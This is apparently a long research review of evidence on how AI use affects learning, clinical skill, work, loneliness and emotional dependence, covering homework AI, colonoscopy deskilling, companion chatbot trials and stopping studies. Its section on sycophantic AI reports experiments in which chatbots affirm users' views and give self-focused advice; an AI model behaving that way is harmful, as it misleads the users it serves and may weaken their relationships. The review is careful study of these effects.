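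The size of the effect is harder to accept than its direction. It equals 1.4 standard deviations, which the World Bank article calls extraordinarily large and compares with a gain of 0.31 from a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. The figure is so high partly because students differ less in their average across seven or nine subjects than in any one subject, so the same percentage drop amounts to more standard deviations. In mathematics alone the effect is 0.84, which is still very large. Yet the time saved on homework was only 5 to 6% of the students' weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students also handed over other schoolwork, and that an hour of homework teaches more than an average hour of study. Both explanations are plausible, but the records cannot confirm either.

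The students also took entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of material. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, high-school entrance scores were 24% lower and college entrance scores 18% lower. These estimates are less certain than those for the monthly exams because they depend on the few students who had started using AI by mid-2023, and because they measure change by comparing an entrance exam with an earlier school exam. Across all AI users, most of whom had started more recently, scores on each entrance exam were about 7% lower.

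Monthly exam scores fell by about 5% among students who said they used AI for an hour a week or less, and by about 30% among those who said they used it for five hours or more. After more than five months with AI, 81% of users finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone without AI. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes had about the same exam scores as non-users who spent the same time.

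People disagree about how to interpret this last finding. The essay *the 50 percent problem* quotes Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, as saying that students with AI do equally well or better once you control for how long they study. The essay objects that controlling for study time erases the main finding. The objection is right if the question is how AI affected these students, because comparing students who study equally long leaves out any harm AI does by leading them to study less. Richards's comparison is relevant to whether students can use AI without losing anything. Some apparently can, though they may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with it.

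The loss has also shrunk. Students who had been using AI for five months scored about 25% lower in early 2023, but only 16% lower in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues found a similar reduction in the loss when they followed only students who had started in October 2022, so a change in who was starting does not explain it. Students or teachers may be adapting. The records don't show whether students would recover if they stopped using AI, because they lost access to it only during exams.

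### Word problems and graphs

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares types of problem because the researchers did not know which students used AI. The data come from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, which employs four of the five researchers. A student can paste an ALEKS word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. A chatbot is much less useful for the graphing problems, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

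If students were handing their work to AI, the two types of problem should have diverged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. School closures during the pandemic, or a general decline in mathematics, should have affected both types. The comparison is therefore valid only if no other change affected word problems alone.

Over nearly three years, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graphing problems. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. On college placement tests, students sped up on word problems only when they took the test unsupervised.

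To see what students had learned, the researchers looked at test questions that ALEKS had assigned at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graphing problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests (95% interval 2% to 44%) and rose by 85% in unsupervised tests.

A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer can mean a drop of only five percentage points. Someone who gets 80% of questions right has odds of 4 to 1, and cutting those odds by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that supervised scores fell from about 80% to 60%, but that would be a fall of more than 60% in the odds, not 25%.

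Rismanchian and colleagues say they can find no other explanation for scores falling under supervision and rising without it. But the fall and the rise could have separate causes. Students who used AI during unsupervised tests would score higher on them whatever they had learned, and something else that made word problems harder, such as weaker reading, could have lowered supervised scores. Students did not become slower at word problems in supervised tests, which is some evidence against weaker reading. The practice times and test results also come from different groups of students, so nobody can link a student's pasted homework to that student's test results.

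The two education studies are more convincing together than either is alone, because they have different weaknesses. A parent's departure might explain why a Chinese student took up AI and fell behind, but it would not make American students worse at word problems while leaving their graphing unchanged. The comparison with graphing will become less useful as AI agents that can see a screen and operate a browser become able to do graphing problems too.

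### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In medicine, the most discussed evidence of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

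Four Polish centres introduced such an AI in late 2021 and had it on for some days and off for others. The researchers studied colonoscopies by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done on days when the AI was off.

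The AI may not have caused this drop, because other conditions that could affect detection also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The first period was also in autumn and the second mostly in winter.

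The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the records did not show why more than a third of the patients had come in, or how long the doctors had spent inspecting the bowel, so the researchers could not adjust for these factors. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest drops, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance.

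Budzyń and colleagues reply that three months is too short for the skills of such experienced doctors to change much for other reasons. By the same reasoning, it is surprising that AI could change them so quickly.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on. This was also below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues take this to mean that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

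Detection rates over the same winter at comparable clinics that never got the AI would have helped to settle this. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies that had such a comparison, with 42 randomly selected US veterans' facilities that had AI and 97 that did not. AI raised detection among doctors of all skill levels, but that result doesn't show how well they detect adenomas once the AI is off.

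*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling in medicine other than the Polish study. A more direct test appeared in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

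| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. They seem to have kept some of that gain afterwards, but what remained nearly disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start each did 25 or fewer examinations after giving up the AI, which would have raised the group's overall rate even if nobody had improved. The experienced doctors' rates did not clearly change in either direction. The researchers had expected the AI to produce a lasting improvement, but they found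 neither that nor a loss.

This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. At the lower end, the detection rate would fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large a fall as in Poland. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing very small adenomas, a count that leaves out growths under 5 millimetres would not show it. The result for the less experienced doctors rests mainly on the other four. Every doctor also went through the phases in the same order, and no group went without AI throughout. Other changes over time could therefore have hidden a loss here, or created the one seen in Poland.

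The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, and may have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen. The Norwegian doctors knew the AI was gone and could get used to searching for themselves again. If that explains the difference, the drop in the Polish study was a lapse of attention that would fade after the AI was removed for good.

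### When an assistant at work goes down

The main evidence that AI can leave a lasting gain at work comes from software failures. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. While the agents chatted with customers, an AI suggested replies that they could use, edit or ignore. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average with the AI. It occasionally failed for between a few minutes and a few hours, and the agents had to work without it.

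The researchers could not tell whether each chat had solved the customer's problem, so they measured how long chats lasted. Compared with before the agents had the AI, chats were about 10 to 15% shorter when it was working and about 15 to 25% shorter during outages, though the outage estimates are imprecise.

The loss of the AI is unlikely to have made the agents faster. The customers who wrote in during the outages may have had easier problems. Outages are a fair test only if they happen at ordinary times, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they studied were rare and not necessarily random.

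The timing of the gain is better evidence of learning than its size. Agents were hardly faster than before they had the AI if an outage came one month after they started using it, but clearly faster if it came after three months. Only agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely in their first month improved in this way; those who had often ignored them were no faster during outages, even after long access. Easier problems or more time in the job would have helped both groups. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how keen they were to improve.

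The analysis has two other weaknesses. A shorter chat is not necessarily a better one, and some of the chats counted as outage chats may have had AI help. The researchers looked at periods in which a large share of chats was affected, but agents who had logged in before a crash could sometimes keep their suggestions. That help would make the agents look more capable on their own than they were. Even without this problem, the result would show only that agents can keep their speed for an afternoon, and they might not keep it for months after losing the AI.

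A planned shutdown would avoid some of these difficulties. According to *the 50 percent problem*, AI companies in China disable their products during the national entrance exams. The exam dates are unrelated to how hard office workers' tasks are that day, so a study of those workers would not be biased by outages that coincide with easy work. But workers who know the dates can put off difficult tasks until the AI is back.

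If the support agents did learn from their AI and the Chinese students apparently did not, the difference may be due to how each group used it. An agent who tries a suggested reply sees at once how the customer reacts and remains responsible for the rest of the conversation. Agents followed only about 38% of the suggestions, so they were judging which ones to use. A student, by contrast, can paste in a homework question and submit the answer without reading it.

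The two groups also had different alternatives to the AI. Before it arrived, the agents' only training was brief weekly coaching, in which a manager might tell them to handle chats faster without explaining how. The students gave up regular homework, one of the better ways to learn. An AI can therefore add to what people learn in a job that teaches them little and reduce what they learn at school, even if its answers are equally good in both settings.

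### Pilots after years of automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, while the support agents had used their AI for months. Trattner summarizes a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that flying skills decay when pilots in automated cockpits rarely practise them. Cognitive skills, such as navigating and remembering procedures, decayed more than skill at handling the aircraft.

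So "losing the skill of flying" is too broad a description, and the same may be true of colonoscopy. The Polish doctors reached the far end of the large bowel in about 99% of examinations both before and after the AI arrived, so they showed no sign of getting worse at handling the instrument. If they lost any skill, it was in noticing what was on the screen, which the AI had been doing for them. Most of what people hand to a chatbot is also cognitive, so the pilots' navigation is a more worrying comparison than their handling of the controls.

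The comparison has limits. Autopilots and navigation displays do not explain their decisions, whereas a chatbot can, and a user who reads the explanations may learn from them. Airlines can also make pilots practise in simulators, while someone who has let an AI write all their code for five years has to arrange their own practice.

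## Trials that give people an AI to talk to for weeks

Researchers study AI companionship by paying people to talk to a randomly assigned chatbot for a few minutes a day, usually for one to four weeks. Most of these trials stop measuring on the day the conversations end.

### Setting the dose of warmth

In the largest of these trials, Kirk and colleagues varied how hard an AI tried to form a relationship with its user. At its warmest, the AI joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and acted as if it were invested in the user, while at its coldest it was formal and impersonal.

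Kirk and colleagues controlled a chatbot's warmth by changing the model's internal workings rather than its written instructions, which a user may undo by asking it to talk like a close friend. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers to produce a reply. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely.

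new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 the researchers add the whole vector, and at −1 they subtract it. The trial used five doses, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model as steadily warmer as the dose rose, and its replies stayed coherent. The researchers estimated that the median AI model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at a dose of 0.28.

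The 2,028 UK adults in the main trial had a session every weekday for four weeks, 21 in total. Each session was a survey followed by a conversation of five to ten minutes. About nine in ten people stayed to the end. The researchers also randomly assigned them to talk about their own lives or debate UK policy, and to use an AI that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month of conversations or the single one, so comparisons between those two groups are weaker evidence.

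### Fading appeal and growing sadness

After the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of that change came from people growing to like the cold models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session. The rest came from people tiring of the warm models, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session. People found warm and cold models equally helpful. They liked the model most at a warmth dose of +0.5 and less at +1.

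Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations with the AI were over for the week, as a measure of separation distress (sadness at the end, or expected end, of contact with an AI). Ratings were 6.04 points higher with the warm models. They also rose by about 2 points a week on average, slightly faster with the warm models. Over the same weeks, people came to feel less connected to the AI and less understood by it, and these feelings declined faster with the warm models. But people who had talked to a warm model ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

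At the end, participants learned that the servers were about to shut down, and could say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, yet 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation. But on average, people were about as likely to say goodbye to a cold model as to a warm one, so some may have been acting out of politeness or curiosity. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

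The model's warmth had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues measured each with a single score that combined standard questionnaires, which covered depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. Emotional health was the same with warm and cold models, with a 95% interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. Social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The intervals are narrow enough that any harm was probably small too. Warm models improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but that benefit shrank over the month.

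The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who talked about their own lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one conversation, so the researchers suspect a missed opportunity rather than direct harm.

### What the 23% figure measures

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals whose wanting and liking had diverged. They used ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was as a measure of liking, and the Friday question about sadness as a measure of wanting. They then estimated the trend in each measure for every participant and sorted people by whether each trend rose or fell.

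| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers say the 23% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less showed signals of dependency formation. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one. Their figures imply that about 25% of people with warm models fitted this profile, compared with about 21% of people with cold ones. The difference was larger between people who discussed their own lives with a warm model and people who debated policy with a cold one, at roughly 27% against 18%, or one extra case for every 11 people.

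Nearly a fifth of the people who debated policy with a deliberately impersonal chatbot also fitted the profile, and it is hard to believe that so many were becoming dependent on it. The sorting counts any rise or fall, however slight, so even people whose feelings barely changed are placed in one of the four cells. The table also shows no unusual tendency for wanting to rise while liking fell. Wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

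The difference between warm and cold models is better evidence, since it comes from random assignment. But the warm models started out more engaging, which left more room for liking to fall. If liking falls in more people, more people will fit the profile of falling liking and rising wanting, even if wanting rises just as often in both groups. Some of the extra cases may therefore be people for whom the novelty had worn off.

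Another problem with the measure of wanting is that separation distress rose mainly in the final week. In the first three weeks, participants stopped talking to the AI only until Monday, but in the fourth they stopped for good. They could therefore give a sadder answer even if their feelings about the AI had not changed. They were also losing work that paid £12 an hour, which may have affected their answers.

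Everyone faced the same ending and the same loss of pay, so neither explains the 6-point gap between warm and cold models. The gap is good evidence that a warm AI makes people sorrier to stop. But sadness at parting is weak evidence of how people fare later, and nobody measured how participants coped after the four weeks.

A month after a single conversation, people who had talked to a warm model were not clearly keener on AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. The long trial had no similar survey a month after it ended, so it can't show whether 20 conversations have a more lasting effect than one.

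### Heavier use and worse outcomes

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

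The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. An early version of the analysis reported that people who used a voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but that result came from comparing people who spent equal time with the chatbot. The voices led people to talk for longer, about 6 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Six minutes a day is therefore typical for someone assigned the expressive voice but heavy use for someone assigned text, so comparing the two loses some of the comparability that random assignment created.

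People who chose to use the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. These associations were small. Long conversations may make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with friends, or people who are becoming lonelier may turn to the chatbot more.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that does not rule out the second reading. Suppose a woman's boyfriend leaves her in the second week. She might then talk to ChatGPT every evening and score as lonelier in the fourth week, and nothing in her first questionnaire would have predicted either. To find out whether longer use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign how long people use the chatbot, or who gives it up, as Zhao and colleagues did with existing ChatGPT users.

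The trial also had few heavy users. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes. Someone who talks to a companion for three hours a night is far outside this range. Emotional dependence was also low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

Fang and colleagues had everyone in their four-week trial use ChatGPT, so the average changes are hard to interpret. Participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with people. ChatGPT could have caused both changes, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could have too.

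### A companion or a crossword

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a group without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

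The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score that covers satisfaction with friends, family and time spent with others. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, several times larger than any health effect that Kirk and colleagues found. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one.

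The groups did differ on one measure during the trial. After one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger need for someone to talk to, for support or for company. The difference was about half a point on a five-point scale, and it was gone by the end of the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would fit the idea that companions encourage human contact. But people may also report needing company because they feel they don't have enough of it.

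People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to believe that it had helped their relationships, but they did not score differently on social health. Users' sense that a companion is good for their friendships may be unreliable, as students' sense that they are learning can be.

Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had carried on. Of those who replied, 62% had kept playing the word games after the trial, and 40% were still playing when surveyed. For talking to Replika, the figures were 22% and 9%. The games were evidently more habit-forming, which counts against the idea that most people who try a companion get hooked. But these participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do might find it harder to stop.

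The six people who still used Replika may also have simply enjoyed it, so their continued use was not necessarily dependence. The same survey included questions about social health, but the published results cover only continued use, so they do not show how people fared without the app.

In a five-week study described by Guingrich and Graziano, Chandra and colleagues (2025) encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about their lives for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more.

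### Relief that is gone by the next day

These trials found little change in loneliness over weeks, but an AI companion can relieve it for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of one activity.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
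| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The drop after YouTube could be due to chance. The AI companion did about as well as a human stranger, though the groups were too small to show that the two are equivalent. A stranger on a paid research platform is also an easy standard of human company to match.

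In a second trial, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported their loneliness once a day. Each conversation reduced loneliness from an average of 36.6 points to 30.7. More people dropped out of the companion group (23% compared with 14%), and if the companion did not help those who left, the true reduction was smaller.

The relief seems to have worn off before the next conversation. Over the week, companion users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before each conversation. The control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth, so people who talked to the AI every day were not clearly less lonely beforehand than people who never did. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups during the week, and De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to the daily check-ins, which participants may have found caring.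 In his later paper, De Freitas calls the relief acute rather than durable. The Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes the team as claiming only that companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness".

Brief relief can still be worth having, just as a phone call to a sister is worthwhile even though its effect may wear off by the next evening. The companion is less worthwhile if it replaces the call. De Freitas cites a trial by Li and colleagues (2026) in which daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person. He notes that the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

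### Flattery and the effort of being understood

A companion could also make human company seem like hard work, which could affect relationships even if the companion takes no time away from them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They compared sycophantic AI, which they define as AI that actively affirms the user's views and reasoning, with a neutral version that presented several perspectives without taking sides.

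In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two versions, then predicted how a conversation about the same problem would go with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). Both effects are small, and the experiment did not track whether people later had the conversation or how hard it was.

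The team then ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Some had 12 conversations with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and the rest had none. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so there was no sign that the sycophantic AI displaced socializing.

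Ibrahim and colleagues think people judged human company by a higher standard after feeling so easily understood by an AI. The group with the sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, but they did not feel significantly less understood by those people than the neutral group did.

The advice itself could also explain the lower satisfaction. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic AI gave more self-focused advice, and people were more inclined to follow it. Someone who drops a friend with an AI's encouragement could be less happy with her social life simply because she has lost that friend. A separate experiment found that one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more, but it did not test what they did afterward.

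It is also unclear whether sycophantic AI lowered people's satisfaction or neutral AI raised it. The researchers tracked satisfaction in weekly surveys, but the group without AI completed only the first and last surveys.

In this trial, people felt increasingly understood by the AI over three weeks, whether it was sycophantic or neutral. This conflicts with the idea that people want an AI more as it satisfies them less. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, that feeling of being understood declined at every level of warmth. The two teams used different models, topics and questions, so it is too early to conclude that conversations with AI generally become less satisfying.

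Kirk and colleagues found that their steering vector made the model both warmer and more sycophantic, so either quality could have caused the sadness people felt at parting from it. A trial could separate the two effects by giving some people a warm AI that disagrees with them and others a cold one that flatters them.

People seem to like being agreed with, at least at first. When 500 people tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' versions for three exchanges each, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. They might choose differently after a month, since the warm models in the UK trial lost more than half their advantage within 20 conversations. Developers who train a model on users' first reactions would miss such a change.

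## Trials in which regular use is stopped or AI therapy ends

The trials that gave people an AI to talk to for weeks mostly recruited people who had not sought one out. Researchers can study how AI affects people who already use it every day by paying them to stop. They can also study what happens after therapy with a chatbot ends, since a course of therapy is meant to end and leave the patient better off.

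### Two weeks without AI assistants

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues had 625 Americans give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. All had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The table shows how the two-week group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| | During the two weeks | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 lower | 0.16 lower |
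| Contact with people in person | 0.18 higher | not asked |
| Support from friends and family | 0.10 higher | not asked |
| Emotional state | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Working time | no clear difference | not asked |
| Feeling competent | no clear difference | 0.18 higher |
| Feeling in charge of one's own life | no clear difference | 0.18 higher |

The gap in daily contact with other people widened over the two weeks, so good intentions in the first few days probably don't fully explain it.

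The effect on loneliness is small. A drop of 0.10 standard deviations would move someone of average loneliness to a point where about 54% of people are lonelier. The published test results imply that the true effect could be from about 0.01 to 0.19. The range at follow-up is about 0.03 to 0.30, so the apparent growth from 0.10 to 0.16 may be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues think that AI can displace human contact even when people don't use it for company. For example, someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT has one less reason to call her mother. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, 19% mentioned seeking more contact in general, and another 42% reported little or no change.

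The effect of stopping was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but it was unrelated to how many minutes a day they used it. That counts against the idea that AI displaces contact by answering small requests, since the heaviest daily users should then gain most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with account age because AI becomes part of people's routines over time. That may be right, but early adopters probably also differ from newcomers in other ways.

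### How far to trust the result

Participants knew how long they had agreed to stop, so those who believe that screens keep people apart may have reported feeling less lonely simply because they had given one up. The comparison group's one-day break was partly meant to reduce this problem, but such a short break probably creates weaker expectations than a two-week one. The two-week group did not also report better moods, which is mildly reassuring because people who were just giving cheerful answers might have done so.

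At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. The two-week group may have returned to their normal use and stayed less lonely for another reason, such as a new habit of asking a colleague first. But if they misjudged their AI use, they may have misjudged their loneliness too. The records vary too much to rule out a modest drop in use, and they do not cover other assistants.

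The uneven dropout described earlier (14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group) could also have distorted the comparison. People whose social lives were picking up may have had less time for surveys. Both groups earned the same for completing the surveys, but the one-day group's bonus for the break was much smaller, so more of these people might have dropped out of that group. That would make the one-day group look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts, but this corrects only for differences they had measured, which would not include a new romantic relationship.

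About 19% of those who finished in the two-week group used AI at some point despite promising not to. These lapses probably made the measured effect smaller. OpenAI funded the payments to participants but had no role in the design or the decision to publish.

The trial probably also missed the most dependent users, because it included only people willing to give up ChatGPT for two weeks in exchange for $40 a week.

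### What stopping looked like at work

Zhao and colleagues did not test any skills, so their study doesn't show that people write or calculate any better after two weeks without an assistant. People may feel more competent because they have discovered that they can manage without one. Unchanged working time also doesn't show that the work was as good, since people can work the same hours and get less done.

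For the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, to go without language models for four working days. Participants put off tasks until the study was over or settled for lower quality. One graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, and a private English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

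Several participants had been reluctant to ask other people for help because they feared being a nuisance. When they had to ask, two found people more helpful than the AI. This fits the idea that assistants replace small exchanges between people. Participants also felt that work they had done alone was more their own.

All ten said AI had held back their skills, and one developer called himself someone "who can't even catch a bug". But nobody tested their skills, and Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption as a sign that people had organized their work around instant help, not as evidence of lost skill. Four days is too short to tell which explanation is right, because trouble that comes only from reorganizing work should take a few weeks to ease.

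One student said she would not have joined in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. People like her can take part in a study of stopping without doing the task for which they most depend on AI.

### Little evidence about committed companion users

Neither study provides much evidence about people who talk to a companion every night. Only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of their participants had never used AI socially. Oh and colleagues deliberately excluded emotional dependence.

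Some companion users stop on their own. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots. But they chose when to stop, and may have done so because they had met someone or got bored. A person who loses a companion she still wants could fare differently, and nobody has yet randomly assigned committed companion users to stop and followed them for months.

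### A therapy that protects people after it ends

Research on depression offers a model of emotional support whose benefits last after it ends. Cognitive therapy teaches patients to check whether their negative beliefs are accurate. Hollon, DeRubeis and colleagues (2005), in *Prevention of Relapse Following Cognitive Therapy vs Medications*, followed 104 people whose moderate to severe depression had improved during 16 weeks of either cognitive therapy or medication. Therapy then stopped, apart from up to three booster sessions over the next year. The researchers randomly assigned the medication patients either to continue or to switch to a placebo, without telling them or their psychiatrists which pills they were taking.

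| | Patients | Relapsed within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive therapy, stopped | 35 | 30.8% |
| Medication, continued | 34 | 47.2% |
| Medication, replaced by a placebo | 35 | 76.2% |

Former therapy patients were much less likely to relapse than people whose medication had been stopped. They also did at least as well as people still taking medication, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. To avoid mistaking withdrawal symptoms for relapse, the researchers counted a relapse during the first month only after three weeks of symptoms, instead of two.

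In the second year, the patients who were still well received none of these treatments. Depression returned in 5 of the 20 who had had therapy and in 7 of the 14 who had stayed on medication until then. The groups were small, but the difference was in the same direction as before.

Hollon and colleagues do not know exactly why the benefit lasts, but they attribute it to therapists training patients from the start to "do the therapy for themselves". Patients test their beliefs as homework, and later sessions prepare them for problems likely to arise after therapy ends. In Vanderbilt University's *Research challenges current guidelines on treating moderate to severe depression* (2005), Hollon describes patients who "walk out of the door with those skills". Education researchers call a similar process transferring responsibility to the learner.

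Hollon has since questioned his own finding. In *Is Cognitive Therapy Enduring or Antidepressant Medications Iatrogenic?* (2020), he notes that only about 60% of patients in a typical trial improve enough to enter the follow-up, and that those who improve with therapy may differ from those who improve with medication. In the 2005 trial, people with personality disorders responded better to medication than to therapy, and were also the most likely to relapse when it was withdrawn. The medication group may therefore have started the follow-up with more patients prone to relapse.

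He also questions the comparison with medication, which might suppress symptoms while prolonging the underlying episode of depression. People would then be worse off when they stopped than if they had never taken it, and therapy would look protective partly because the drug had done harm. In a later trial, all 452 patients took medication, and those who also had cognitive therapy were no better protected afterwards.

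The other evidence still favours therapy overall. By Hollon's count, seven of eight relevant trials found a lasting advantage. Voderholzer and colleagues' pooled result also favoured psychotherapy. Only two of nine trials individually showed a significant advantage over medication, but the trials in their review averaged only about 60 patients.

### Therapy chatbots when the programme is over

Many therapy chatbots teach the same techniques, so their users might also keep some benefit after they stop. The best-known trial of a generative AI therapist cannot show whether they do. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Dartmouth's Therabot or join a waiting list. Therabot users received daily prompts to talk to it for four weeks.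 For the next four weeks, the prompts stopped but users still had access to the chatbot.

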